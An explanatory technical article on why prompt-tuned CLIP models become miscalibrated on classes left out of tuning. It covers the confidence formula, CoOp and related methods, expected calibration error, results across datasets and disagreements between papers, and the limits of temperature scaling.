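# Why prompt-tuned CLIP is miscalibrated on classes it was not trained on

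## How CLIP classifies images and how its confidence is checked

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model OpenAI released in 2021, classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts. To sort pet photographs by breed, a user writes one text per breed, such as "a photo of a beagle" or "a photo of a boxer", and CLIP picks the text that best fits each photograph. The user can change the list of breeds without retraining the model. CLIP also gives a probability for each choice, called its confidence, which should match how often choices made with that confidence are correct.

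Many users adapt CLIP to a task by prompt tuning, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors learned from labelled images. This usually raises accuracy on the classes in those images. On other classes of the same kind, the model's confidence often no longer matches its accuracy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* that tuned models tend to be overconfident on the classes left out of tuning. They describe their study as the first of this mismatch.

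### From an image to a probability

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector called the image feature, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector called the text feature. The two vectors have the same number of dimensions, and each has length one, so their dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowered that image's similarity to the other texts.

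A classifier comes almost for free from this. Take K candidate classes, put each class name into the sentence "a photo of a …", and compute the K text features once. For a new image with feature *f*, the score of class *c*, called its logit, is the cosine similarity of *f* with that class's text feature *w*, times a fixed multiplier *s*, the logit scale. The softmax function then turns the K logits into probabilities that add up to one:

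$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cdot\cos(f,w_c)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(s\cdot\cos(f,w_j)\big)},\qquad s\approx 100$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

CLIP learns its logit scale during training. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 (equivalent to a temperature of 0.07) and capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. Later papers treat it as a constant of 100. Their notation can mislead because some multiply the cosine by 100, others divide it by a "temperature" of 0.01, and several use the same Greek letter for both.

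Because this multiplier is large, small changes in the features can change CLIP's confidence a lot. Suppose there are two candidates, and the image's cosine similarity to one is 0.01 higher than to the other. The logits then differ by 1, and the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%. A difference of 0.02 gives 88.1%, and a difference of 0.05 gives 99.3%. Without the multiplier, a difference of 0.01 would give only 50.2%.

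The same lead in cosine similarity gives a lower probability when there are more candidate classes. If one class out of 50 leads each of the other 49 by 0.01, its probability is only 5.3%. If it leads them by 0.05, its probability is 75%. So a change in the text features that increases the top class's lead by a few hundredths can turn a low-confidence prediction into a high-confidence one without changing which class is predicted.

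The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so an image that matches every candidate class poorly can still get a confidence of 99% for the closest one.

### Prompt tuning

The wording around the class name matters more than one might expect. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% in accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, report a case on another dataset, Caltech101, where inserting the word "a" before the class name added more than 5%. Finding good wordings by hand is slow. Their method, Context Optimization or CoOp, lets training find them, and it drops the requirement that the result consist of actual words:

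1. Take a row of context vectors, each with 512 numbers, the size of CLIP's word embeddings. They stand where "a photo of a" stood. The default in the paper is 16 vectors with random starting values.
2. For every class in the training data, append the embedding of the class name to this row and run the whole sequence through the text encoder. The output is the text feature of that class.
3. Compute the probability of each labelled image's true class with the formula above. The loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the images.
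4. Trace the loss back through the text encoder and adjust the context vectors so as to lower it. Then repeat from step 2.

Prompt tuning keeps CLIP's own weights frozen. By default, it learns 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers and needs very few images. Zhou and colleagues tried 1 to 16 images per class, and the calibration studies generally use 16.

Two things about this design matter later. The image encoder works exactly as before, so an image has the same feature before and after CoOp, and any change in confidence must come from the text features. And all classes share the same context vectors. A user can therefore append the name of a class that had no images in the training data and obtain a text feature for it. The learned context moves that feature too, although nothing in the training checked where it ended up. (CoOp also has a version with separate context vectors for each class, but there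 is no straightforward way to carry those over to a new class.)

KgCoOp, short for Knowledge-guided Context Optimization, tries to limit this movement. It adds a penalty to the cross-entropy which grows as the text features of the trained classes move away from the ones that the hand-written prompt gives. A weight sets how much the penalty counts. Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, use a weight of 8, and at a weight of zero the method is CoOp again. (Their printed formula adds the similarity to a loss that training minimises, which would drive the features apart. The sign is evidently a slip, since their text describes the opposite.)

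Four other methods appear repeatedly in the calibration literature. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoCoOp. The descriptions of the other three follow the grouping in Wang and colleagues (2024).

| Method | What tuning learns | Does the image feature change? |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | Context vectors, plus a small network that adds an image-dependent vector to each of them | No |
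| ProGrad | Context vectors, with zero-shot CLIP as a teacher | No |
| MaPLe | Vectors on both the text side and the image side | Yes |
| PromptSRC | Vectors on both sides, with zero-shot CLIP as a teacher | Yes |

"Zero-shot CLIP" here means the original model with a hand-written prompt. CoCoOp is unusual because it uses a small network to change the prompt based on the image feature. The image feature itself doesn't change, but each class has a slightly different text feature for every image.

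### The test with trained and unseen classes

The standard experiment also comes from the CoCoOp paper. It uses 11 image datasets: ImageNet and Caltech101 for general objects, five fine-grained sets (pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft), and one each for scenes, human actions, textures and satellite images. The experimenter splits each dataset's classes into two halves and tunes the prompt on images from one half. Papers call these trained classes "base" classes and the unseen classes in the other half "new" classes. The experimenter then tests the model on each half separately, and the model chooses only among the class names in that half. Most studies use the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and average over three runs.

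Choosing among half of the classes is easier than choosing among all of them. Zhou and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP classifies 72.4% of images correctly on the trained half of ImageNet and 68.1% on the unseen half, while Wang and colleagues report 66.7% on all 1,000 classes. Confidence also depends on the list of candidate classes, because each extra name adds a term to the denominator of the softmax. Calibration measured in this test may therefore differ for a user with a longer or shorter list.

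The datasets also differ greatly in size. EuroSAT, which covers types of land cover in satellite images, has five classes in each half and 80 tuning images. ImageNet has 500 classes in each half and 8,000 tuning images. The published averages weight every dataset equally, so EuroSAT affects them as much as ImageNet does.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the baseline, zero-shot CLIP, used a hand-written prompt for each dataset that had been tuned intensively on all the classes in the test data. Zero-shot CLIP therefore had some indirect help on the unseen classes, which CoOp and its relatives did not get from their learned vectors.

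Researchers call this setting "open-vocabulary" because the tuned model has to handle class names that were not used in tuning. The test is narrower than the term suggests, because every test image belongs to one of the candidate classes. The model is never given, for example, a photograph of a tractor with only dog breeds to choose from. If it were, the softmax probabilities would still add up to one, so the top breed would get at least 1/K and would always be wrong, even if the model were well calibrated on unseen classes. The test also never puts trained and unseen names on the same list, so it would not reveal a tendency to choose trained classes for images of unseen ones.

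### Calibration, ECE and the signed gap

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. For example, it correctly classifies 80% of the images to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. Formally, for every *q* between 0 and 1, a prediction made with confidence *q* has probability *q* of being correct.

A test set contains few images with a confidence of exactly 0.8, so researchers sort the images into bins by confidence. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method, with bins of equal width, in *Contrast-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*. With ten bins, all images with a confidence above 0.8 and up to 0.9 go into one bin. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence at that level,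 and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence over the bins, where each bin counts in proportion to the images in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of images in bin *b*, and *N* is the total number of images. Papers usually report the result in percentage points.

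Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over all images, is positive when the model is overconfident on the whole and negative when it is underconfident. Wang and colleagues plot a signed error of this kind, called ECE*, for individual classes.

A model's confidence can differ from its accuracy. Suppose a model classifies ten images. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to six of them and gets four of those right. It assigns a confidence of 0.6 to the other four and gets three right.

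| Bin | Images | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Weighted by share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 90.0% | 66.7% | +23.3 points | +14 points |
| Low | 4 | 60.0% | 75.0% | −15.0 points | −6 points |

ECE adds the absolute values, 14 and 6, which gives 20 points. Adding the signed values, 14 and −6, gives a signed gap of 8 points, which equals the mean confidence of 78% minus the accuracy of 70%.

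ECE can never be smaller than the size of the signed gap. The proof takes two steps. The mean confidence over all images is the average of the bins' confidences, weighted by their share of the images, and the same holds for accuracy. So the signed gap is a weighted sum over bins:

$$\text{signed gap}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b\big)$$

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the sum of the absolute values of these terms is the ECE. Hence

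$$\big|\text{signed gap}\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}.$$

The absolute difference between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy is a lower bound on its ECE, whatever bins are used. The two are equal exactly when no two bins err in opposite directions. If a paper reports mean confidence and accuracy, and its ECE is close to this bound, nearly all of the error is in the same direction. The ECE alone does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

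The same argument applies inside a bin, so merging two bins can lower the ECE but never raise it. Putting all ten images of the example into a single bin lowers the ECE from 20 points to 8. Small differences in ECE between papers that use different numbers of bins therefore mean little.

### What a low ECE does not show

A model can have an ECE near zero and still be useless. For example, a program that guesses at random among the five unseen classes of EuroSAT, with 20% confidence each time, will be right on about a fifth of the images, so its calibration will be almost perfect. Less extreme cases are more of a worry in practice. If a classifier is right 70% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 70%, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help decide which predictions a person should check.

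Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin at 80% confidence holds equal numbers of images from two classes, and the model classifies 95% of one class and 65% of the other correctly. The bin's accuracy is 80%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the confidence is 15 points too low for the first class and 15 points too high for the second. This matters for CLIP in particular because prompt tuning can move the text features of some classes more than others.

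Some papers report other measures beside ECE, such as the maximum calibration error. This is usually defined as the gap in the worst bin, so it cannot be smaller than the ECE, which is an average of the gaps. Wang and colleagues list a maximum error of 1.21 points for zero-shot CLIP on unseen classes, but an ECE of 4.61. Their maximum error therefore cannot be the gap in the worst bin, and it is not an upper bound on how wrong the confidence can be. They probably multiplied each bin's gap by its share of the images before taking the maximum.

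Finally, chance alone produces some calibration error. If a bin holds ten images, all at 75% confidence, the model can get seven or eight right but not seven and a half, so the bin shows a gap of at least 5 points however good the model is. This error shrinks as the number of images per bin grows. Wang and colleagues count 828 test images in the unseen half of DTD, a texture dataset, and 25,000 in the unseen half of ImageNet. If the confidences were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would on average show an ECE of about 3.5 points on DTD and 0.6 on ImageNet (less if most confidences were close to 100%). A difference of one or two points on a dataset as small as DTD may therefore be noise.

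## What happens to confidence and accuracy after tuning

After tuning with CoOp, CLIP gets many more images of the trained classes right, and its confidence rises roughly in line with its accuracy. On the unseen classes, it gets fewer images right than before, and its confidence is far too high. Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both halves of the 11 standard datasets with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and 16 tuning images per class. The table gives their averages in percent.

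| Method | ECE, trained | ECE, unseen | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 4.61 | 69.49 | 74.32 |
| CoOp | 3.07 | 14.58 | 82.97 | 61.74 |
| DePT | 6.04 | 14.58 | 83.70 | 65.04 |
| CoCoOp | 3.60 | 6.14 | 80.57 | 72.47 |
| CoPrompt | 2.56 | 5.96 | 82.32 | 73.29 |
| MaPLe | 2.75 | 5.46 | 82.11 | 73.89 |
| KgCoOp | 5.82 | 4.48 | 82.29 | 72.21 |
| PromptKD | 4.73 | 4.38 | 85.74 | 79.80 |

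DePT (decoupled prompt tuning) and CoPrompt (consistency-guided prompt learning) are later variants of prompt tuning. PromptKD trains the prompt to imitate a teacher model.

The unseen halves are easier than the trained ones, so each method is best compared with zero-shot CLIP in the same column. Zero-shot CLIP, which had no labelled images from either half, classifies 74.32% of images correctly on the unseen halves and 69.49% on the trained ones. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, CoOp gains 13.5 points of accuracy on the trained classes but loses 12.6 on the unseen ones, where its ECE more than triples. DePT's results are similar. The other five methods lose at most about two points of accuracy on unseen classes (PromptKD gains more than five), and their ECE there stays between 4.38 and 6.14. CoOp and DePT therefore have both the largest accuracy losses and the worst calibration on unseen classes.

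Wang and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods and concluded that tuned models are overconfident on unseen classes and tend to be underconfident on trained ones. They found this surprising, since one might expect a model to be more confident on the classes it was trained on. Their averages support the conclusion much more for some methods than for others. On unseen classes, only CoOp (13.84), CoCoOp (6.29) and MaPLe (5.77) had a higher ECE than zero-shot CLIP (4.43). KgCoOp, ProGrad, PromptSRC and ProDA, which learns a distribution of prompts, had slightly lower ECEs, between 3.84 and 4.36. On trained classes, CoOp was better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP, and KgCoOp, ProGrad and ProDA had the largest calibration errors.

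In practice, the main calibration problem with CoOp is overconfidence on unseen classes, while with KgCoOp it is underconfidence on trained classes, where its penalty holds confidence down as accuracy rises. On the car dataset StanfordCars, for example, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an ECE of 2.59 for CoOp on trained classes and 11.81 on unseen ones. For KgCoOp, they measured 11.42 on trained classes and 3.35 on unseen ones.

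### How much of the gap is lost accuracy

Overconfidence can grow because confidence rises or because accuracy falls. Few papers report mean confidence, but we can bound it from the table because it differs from accuracy by at most the ECE. Averaged over the 11 datasets, zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence on the unseen classes was at least 74.32 − 4.61 = 69.71%, and CoOp's was at most 61.74 + 14.58 = 76.32%. Confidence therefore rose by at most 6.6 points, while accuracy fell by 12.6. Lost accuracy accounts for at least 65% of the shift towards overconfidence.

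*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) reports that CoOp's accuracy fell from 78.60% to 62.83% on the unseen half of UCF101, a dataset of human actions, and from 60.60% to 52.98% on the unseen half of DTD, a texture dataset. These drops are hard to reconcile with the common account that tuning inflates confidence while accuracy stays the same. Wang and colleagues (2025) give that account when discussing experiments on the same two datasets, describing CoOp's accuracy on new classes as "nearly unchanged".

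The exact split between higher confidence and lower accuracy depends on which experiments are used. In those of Sharifdeen and colleagues, CoOp keeps more of its accuracy, with 68.32% on unseen classes and an ECE of 12.45. By the same calculation, confidence could have risen by up to 10.9 points while accuracy fell by 6.0 points, so either change could be the larger one. These figures are averages, and individual datasets can behave differently.

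On the trained classes, CoOp's mean confidence was at least 79.90% and zero-shot CLIP's was at most 73.07%, so tuning with CoOp raised mean confidence by at least 6.8 points. KgCoOp raised it by at least 3.4 points, but also raised accuracy by 12.8 points.

### Differences between datasets

ECE on unseen classes varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. These are the values Wang and colleagues (2024) measured for each dataset. The last column is for FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), which updates all the weights of both encoders instead of learning a prompt.

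| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | KgCoOp | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 1.60 | 4.08 | 1.96 | 2.80 |
| OxfordPets | 3.42 | 1.83 | 3.16 | 0.73 |
| StanfordCars | 3.31 | 12.50 | 2.81 | 19.90 |
| Flowers102 | 4.91 | 18.34 | 5.99 | 20.58 |
| Food101 | 1.83 | 3.83 | 1.98 | 5.74 |
| FGVCAircraft | 6.55 | 28.44 | 12.53 | 36.52 |
| SUN397 | 3.48 | 13.70 | 1.28 | 21.72 |
| DTD | 6.86 | 26.86 | 7.03 | 12.30 |
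| EuroSAT | 9.12 | 12.71 | 6.82 | 5.32 |
| UCF101 | 5.52 | 19.24 | 2.64 | 11.98 |
| ImageNet | 2.09 | 10.69 | 1.80 | 8.42 |
| Average | 4.43 | 13.84 | 4.36 | 13.27 |

CoOp is better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on OxfordPets but worse on the other ten datasets. The gap on those ten ranges from 2 points on Food101 to 22 on FGVCAircraft, where the classes are aircraft variants such as the Boeing 737-300 and 737-400. A user who tunes CLIP only on cat and dog breeds may therefore never notice a problem.

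KgCoOp has a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP on six of the 11 datasets, and its average ECE is about the same. But on FGVCAircraft, its ECE is almost twice zero-shot CLIP's. Of the seven prompt-tuning methods in the study, only ProDA has a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP on that dataset.

On ImageNet, most of the seven methods are better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on the unseen classes and worse on the trained ones. Five of them have an unseen-class ECE below zero-shot CLIP's 2.09 (all but CoOp and MaPLe), with ProDA lowest at 1.59. On the trained classes all seven are above its 1.51, with ProDA highest at 4.82. (In a separate comparison for ProDA, Wang and colleagues list zero-shot CLIP at 3.58 on ImageNet's trained classes. That is its average over all 11 datasets, so the damage on the trained classes is larger than it looks there.)

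For DTD, Wang and colleagues also list the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. With CoOp, confidence is too high in every bin that contains images:

- Between 0.1 and 0.5, it exceeds accuracy by 16 to 20 points.
- Between 0.5 and 0.8, the gap is 30 to 38 points.
- Between 0.8 and 0.9, it reaches 41.6 points, so fewer than half of these predictions are correct.
- Above 0.9, it falls back to 18.6 points, which still means that roughly a fifth to three tenths of the predictions are wrong.

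CoOp is not underconfident in any bin, so practically all of its ECE of 26.86 on this dataset comes from overconfidence. The overconfidence is also worst at high confidence, where it does the most harm. Someone who accepts the model's answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.8, and checks the rest by hand, would accept many wrong answers. MaPLe shows a similar but less regular pattern, with a gap of 38 points between confidence and accuracy in the 0.6 to 0.7 bin and one low-confidence bin where it is underconfident by 13 points. ProGrad's gap does not exceed 8.1 points in any bin.

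### More images, other encoders, other kinds of tuning

More labelled images usually make a tuned model more accurate, but they can worsen its calibration on unseen classes. In *M-PFT*, Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026) tuned CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe with 4, 8, 16 and 32 images per class. With more images, the ECE fell on the trained classes and rose on the unseen ones. The extra images come only from trained classes, so they provide no training signal for correcting errors on the unseen ones.

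Changing the image encoder does not remove the problem either. On Flowers102, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that CoOp's unseen-class ECE was 15.72 with ResNet-50 (an older convolutional network), 21.07 with ViT-B/32 and 18.34 with ViT-B/16. Across the same encoders, CoCoOp's ECE rose from 6.00 to 9.71 to 11.49, while ProGrad's stayed between 4.1 and 5.5. Ahamed and colleagues tested CoOp on ten datasets (the usual ones without ImageNet) and report unseen-class ECEs of 9.38, 10.13 and 12.63 for these three encoders, even though accuracy on those classes rose from 59.57% to 65.09% to 69.25%.

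The FLYP results show that miscalibration can occur without learned prompts. FLYP's average ECE of 13.27 is close to CoOp's, but its ECE is much higher than CoOp's on cars, aircraft and the scenes of SUN397, and less than half of CoOp's on DTD and EuroSAT. Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested two methods that adapt only the image side, visual prompt tuning and CLIP-Adapter, on Flowers102, StanfordCars, DTD and UCF101. Their average ECE on the unseen classes was 6.99 and 6.71, respectively, compared with 5.66 for zero-shot CLIP and 19.06 for CoOp on the same datasets. Although only four datasets were tested, the large difference suggests that changes to the text features matter a great deal.

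Until recently nearly all of this evidence concerned OpenAI's CLIP. Ahamed and colleagues repeated their tests with SigLIP, a similar model from Google that was trained with a different loss. These are some of their ECEs on the unseen classes, again over ten datasets:

| Method | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.65 | 3.22 |
| CoOp | 12.63 | 6.94 |
| CoCoOp | 5.55 | 5.57 |
| MaPLe | 6.18 | 4.66 |
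| KgCoOp | 3.90 | 3.48 |
| Average of nine tuning methods | 5.98 | 4.31 |

Tuned SigLIP has the same problem in a milder form. On unseen classes, CoOp roughly doubles SigLIP's ECE, whereas it nearly triples CLIP's, and it lowers SigLIP's accuracy by 5.5 points. But the problem affects more methods on SigLIP. Eight of the nine calibrate worse than the zero-shot model on unseen classes, compared with four of the nine on CLIP. On the trained classes, tuning improved SigLIP's calibration, with an average ECE of 2.75 across the nine methods, compared with 4.64 for zero-shot SigLIP.

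### How good the starting point is

Comparisons like these assume that zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated and that tuning makes its calibration worse. Both papers by Wang and colleagues attribute this view to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021). It is about right for ordinary photographs. Zero-shot CLIP's ECE is 1.51 on one half of ImageNet and 2.09 on the other.

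Zero-shot CLIP is less well calibrated on other datasets. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, its ECE is 8.35 on the half of the classes used for tuning and 9.12 on the unseen half. On the tuning half of Caltech101, its ECE is 6.49, which CoOp reduces to 0.75. Wang and colleagues (2025) also measured zero-shot CLIP on variants of ImageNet that keep the class names but change the kind of picture. Its ECE was 4.88 on sketches and 8.34 on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that are hard for image classifiers.

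The starting point is worst on pathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue:

| Method | ECE, trained | ECE, unseen | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 29.80 | 15.27 | 24.64 | 44.71 |
| CoOp | 1.56 | 61.28 | 92.52 | 31.58 |
| KgCoOp | 13.45 | 12.45 | 87.77 | 40.80 |

CoOp turns CLIP from a poor classifier of the trained tissue types into a very good one with almost perfect calibration, but the same learned prompt does very badly on the unseen types. If the 61-point calibration error on the unseen types is all overconfidence, the model was about 93% confident on average and right on fewer than a third of the images. Testing only on the trained types would not reveal this problem.

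On medical images, KgCoOp harms calibration far less, but its ECE of 12.45 is still poor. Keeping a tuned model close to zero-shot CLIP preserves good calibration only where zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated, and on these images it is not.

### Papers disagree about the same methods

Different papers report different numbers for the same method on unseen classes, before any attempt at correction:

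| Method | Wang and colleagues (2024) | Wang and colleagues (2025) | Sharifdeen and colleagues | Ahamed and colleagues (ten datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 13.84 | 14.58 | 12.45 | 12.63 |
| MaPLe | 5.77 | 5.46 | 5.76 | 6.18 |
| KgCoOp | 4.36 | 4.48 | 3.71 | 3.90 |
| PromptSRC | 3.84 | 4.15 | – | 4.57 |
| ProDA | 4.27 | – | – | 9.03 |

The first three methods rank in the same order in all four columns, and CoOp is always far behind the other two. However, the four columns are probably weaker evidence than four independent results would be. With ImageNet excluded, Sharifdeen and colleagues' averages for CoOp and KgCoOp match those of Ahamed and colleagues to the second decimal, in both accuracy and ECE. The two papers share an author and apparently report the same runs.

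Averages can also agree by coincidence. The two papers with averages of 5.76 and 5.77 for MaPLe differ by 3.6 points on DTD and by 2.6 points in the other direction on EuroSAT. MaPLe's ECE on EuroSAT is 6.06 in the 2025 results of Wang and colleagues and 11.68 in those of Sharifdeen and colleagues, a difference large enough to move the average over 11 datasets by half a point.

The discrepancy between the two papers is most serious for ProDA. Excluding ImageNet, its average calibration error in the 2024 study is 4.54, half of what Ahamed and colleagues report for the same ten datasets. ProDA appears about as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP in the 2024 study, but nearly as bad as CoOp in Ahamed and colleagues' results.

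Zero-shot CLIP's average ECE on unseen classes is 4.43 in the earlier paper by Wang and colleagues and 4.61 in the later one, even though it involves no training and so no random variation between training runs. The whole difference comes from DTD, where the ECE rose from 6.86 to 8.89 while the other ten values stayed the same.

Random seeds alone can hardly explain ProDA's 4.5 points. Ahamed and colleagues trained MMRL, one of the better-calibrated methods, with three seeds, and the standard deviation of its unseen-class ECE averaged 0.47 points across the datasets. If the fluctuations are independent, the standard deviation of a ten-dataset average is only about 0.15 points. CoOp may well vary more than MMRL. The training settings also differ. Sharifdeen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 8 images, while Wang and colleagues (2024) trained CoOp with a learning rate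 of 0.002 and batches of 32.

The ECE reported for a method before correction can differ between papers by about as much as a new correction lowers it. On trained classes, Sharifdeen and colleagues lower CoOp's ECE from 6.35 to 2.93, but the 2024 study reports 2.95 for CoOp without any correction. More than half of the difference between the two uncorrected values comes from FGVCAircraft, where Sharifdeen and colleagues report 25.70 and the 2024 study reports 5.56. On unseen classes, the correction that Wang and colleagues (2025) propose lowers PromptSRC's ECE from 4.15 to 3.80, but the same group had measured 3.84 without correction a year earlier. Their 2025 paper also gives three different averages for MaPLe with this correction: 4.26, 4.44 and 4.71.

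A gain of a few tenths of a point may be real within one set of runs, but it is smaller than the change that another laboratory's rerun of the baseline can bring. The large effects, such as CoOp's ECE of 12 to 15 on unseen classes, are safe from this objection. (Combined scores need care as well. The "harmonic mean" of the two halves that Wang and colleagues (2025) report is in fact their ordinary average. For CoOp it comes to 8.8, and a true harmonic mean would be 5.1.)

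## How this differs from ordinary miscalibration

Neural networks are often overconfident, and ordinary image classifiers have a simple remedy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard account of both the problem and the remedy. It compared an old five-layer network, LeNet, with a modern 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 16.53.

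### The ordinary case

Ordinary miscalibration comes from the training loss. Suppose an image has two candidate classes and the correct one leads by 2 logits. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.127. If the lead grows to 4 logits, the loss drops to 0.018, even though the prediction was already correct. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising confidence. But the network gets some test images wrong, so its confidence on test images ends up higher than its accuracy.

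Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that, late in training, its loss on test images rose while its error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. The network was classifying images more accurately, but its probabilities were becoming less reliable. Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, but they did not claim to have proved that size was the cause.

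The remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits *z* by one number *T* before the softmax:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predictions and the accuracy do too. To find *T*, one takes labelled images that were not used in training and picks the value with the lowest cross-entropy on them. (In CLIP, a temperature of 2 has the same effect as halving the logit scale from 100 to 50.)

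This lowered the ResNet's ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 on CIFAR-100, and a DenseNet's from 6.28 to 1.99 on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate multiplier for each class, and the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that these networks were too confident by about the same factor for every class, so a single multiplier was enough to correct them.

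All of this assumes that the training images, the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution.

### What changes with unseen classes

Guo and colleagues found that networks were overconfident on new images of the classes they had been trained on. CoOp is well calibrated on such images and becomes badly overconfident only when it is given class names it was not trained on.

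In the ordinary case, accuracy was still improving while calibration got worse, but on unseen classes CoOp is usually less accurate than zero-shot CLIP. Temperature scaling can lower CoOp's confidence to match its reduced accuracy, but it can't restore the lost accuracy.

Fitting a temperature also requires labelled images, and by definition the user has none of the unseen classes, since a user who had some could tune on them. Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore took their calibration images only from the trained classes, using 25,000 for ImageNet and four per class for the other datasets, or 96 in total for DTD and 20 for EuroSAT. Test-time prompt tuning, a related technique that adjusts the prompt to each unlabelled test image separately, has the same problem. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) notes that no labelled validation set exists in that setting, so the temperature has to come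 from somewhere else.

A prompt-tuned model can be overconfident on one group of classes and underconfident on the other, where one group was used in tuning and the other was not. Ahamed and colleagues describe this pattern as typical of prompt-tuned models. A single temperature fails whenever the two groups need different temperatures, even if the model is overconfident on both or underconfident on both.

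### Why one temperature cannot correct both halves

Suppose a tuned model chooses between two trained classes in one test and between two unseen classes in another. On images of the trained classes, its top class always leads by 1 logit, which gives a confidence of 73%, but 88% of these predictions are correct. On images of the unseen classes, its top class always leads by 2 logits, which gives a confidence of 88%, but only 73% are correct.

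| Temperature | Confidence on trained classes (accuracy 88%) | Confidence on unseen classes (accuracy 73%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 62% | 73% |

A temperature of 0.5 calibrates the trained half perfectly but raises the error on the unseen half from 15 points to 25. A temperature of 2 calibrates the unseen half perfectly but raises the error on the trained half. No single temperature calibrates both, because dividing both leads by the same *T* leaves the unseen-class lead twice as large. The model therefore remains more confident on the unseen classes, although it is less accurate there.

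One could use two temperatures, one for the classes the prompt was tuned on and one for the unseen classes. But setting the second would require labelled images of the unseen classes, or some other way of estimating how much to soften the predictions.

### The test with CoOp

Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this test with CoOp on the 11 standard datasets. They fitted the temperature once on images of the trained classes and once, as an experiment, on images of the unseen ones. These are the average ECEs:

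| Test images | No correction | Temperature from trained classes | Temperature from unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classes | 2.95 | 2.57 | 13.05 |
| Unseen classes | 13.84 | 12.95 | 7.56 |

The temperature fitted on the trained classes hardly helps on the unseen ones, because there was little error to correct on the trained classes and so the fit changed little. The temperature fitted on the unseen classes removes almost half of the error there, but it makes the model about as badly calibrated on the trained classes as it had been on the unseen ones.

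Even the small improvement in average ECE, from 13.84 to 12.95, is misleading because it depends on one dataset. On DTD, the trained-class temperature lowered CoOp's ECE from 26.86 to 10.67, but the average over the other ten datasets rose from 12.54 to 13.18. The temperature lowered ECE on four datasets (DTD, SUN397, FGVCAircraft and ImageNet) and raised it on the other seven. On UCF101, for example, ECE rose from 19.24 to 23.47.

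### Other methods do worse

For the other methods in the study, the trained-class temperature raised the unseen-class error every time:

| Method | Trained, before | Trained, after | Unseen, before | Unseen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 3.76 | 4.43 | 5.20 |
| CoOp | 2.95 | 2.57 | 13.84 | 12.95 |
| MaPLe | 2.76 | 2.55 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| CoCoOp | 3.71 | 3.25 | 6.29 | 9.18 |
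| PromptSRC | 3.76 | 2.52 | 3.84 | 6.77 |
| ProDA | 5.11 | 3.05 | 4.27 | 7.70 |
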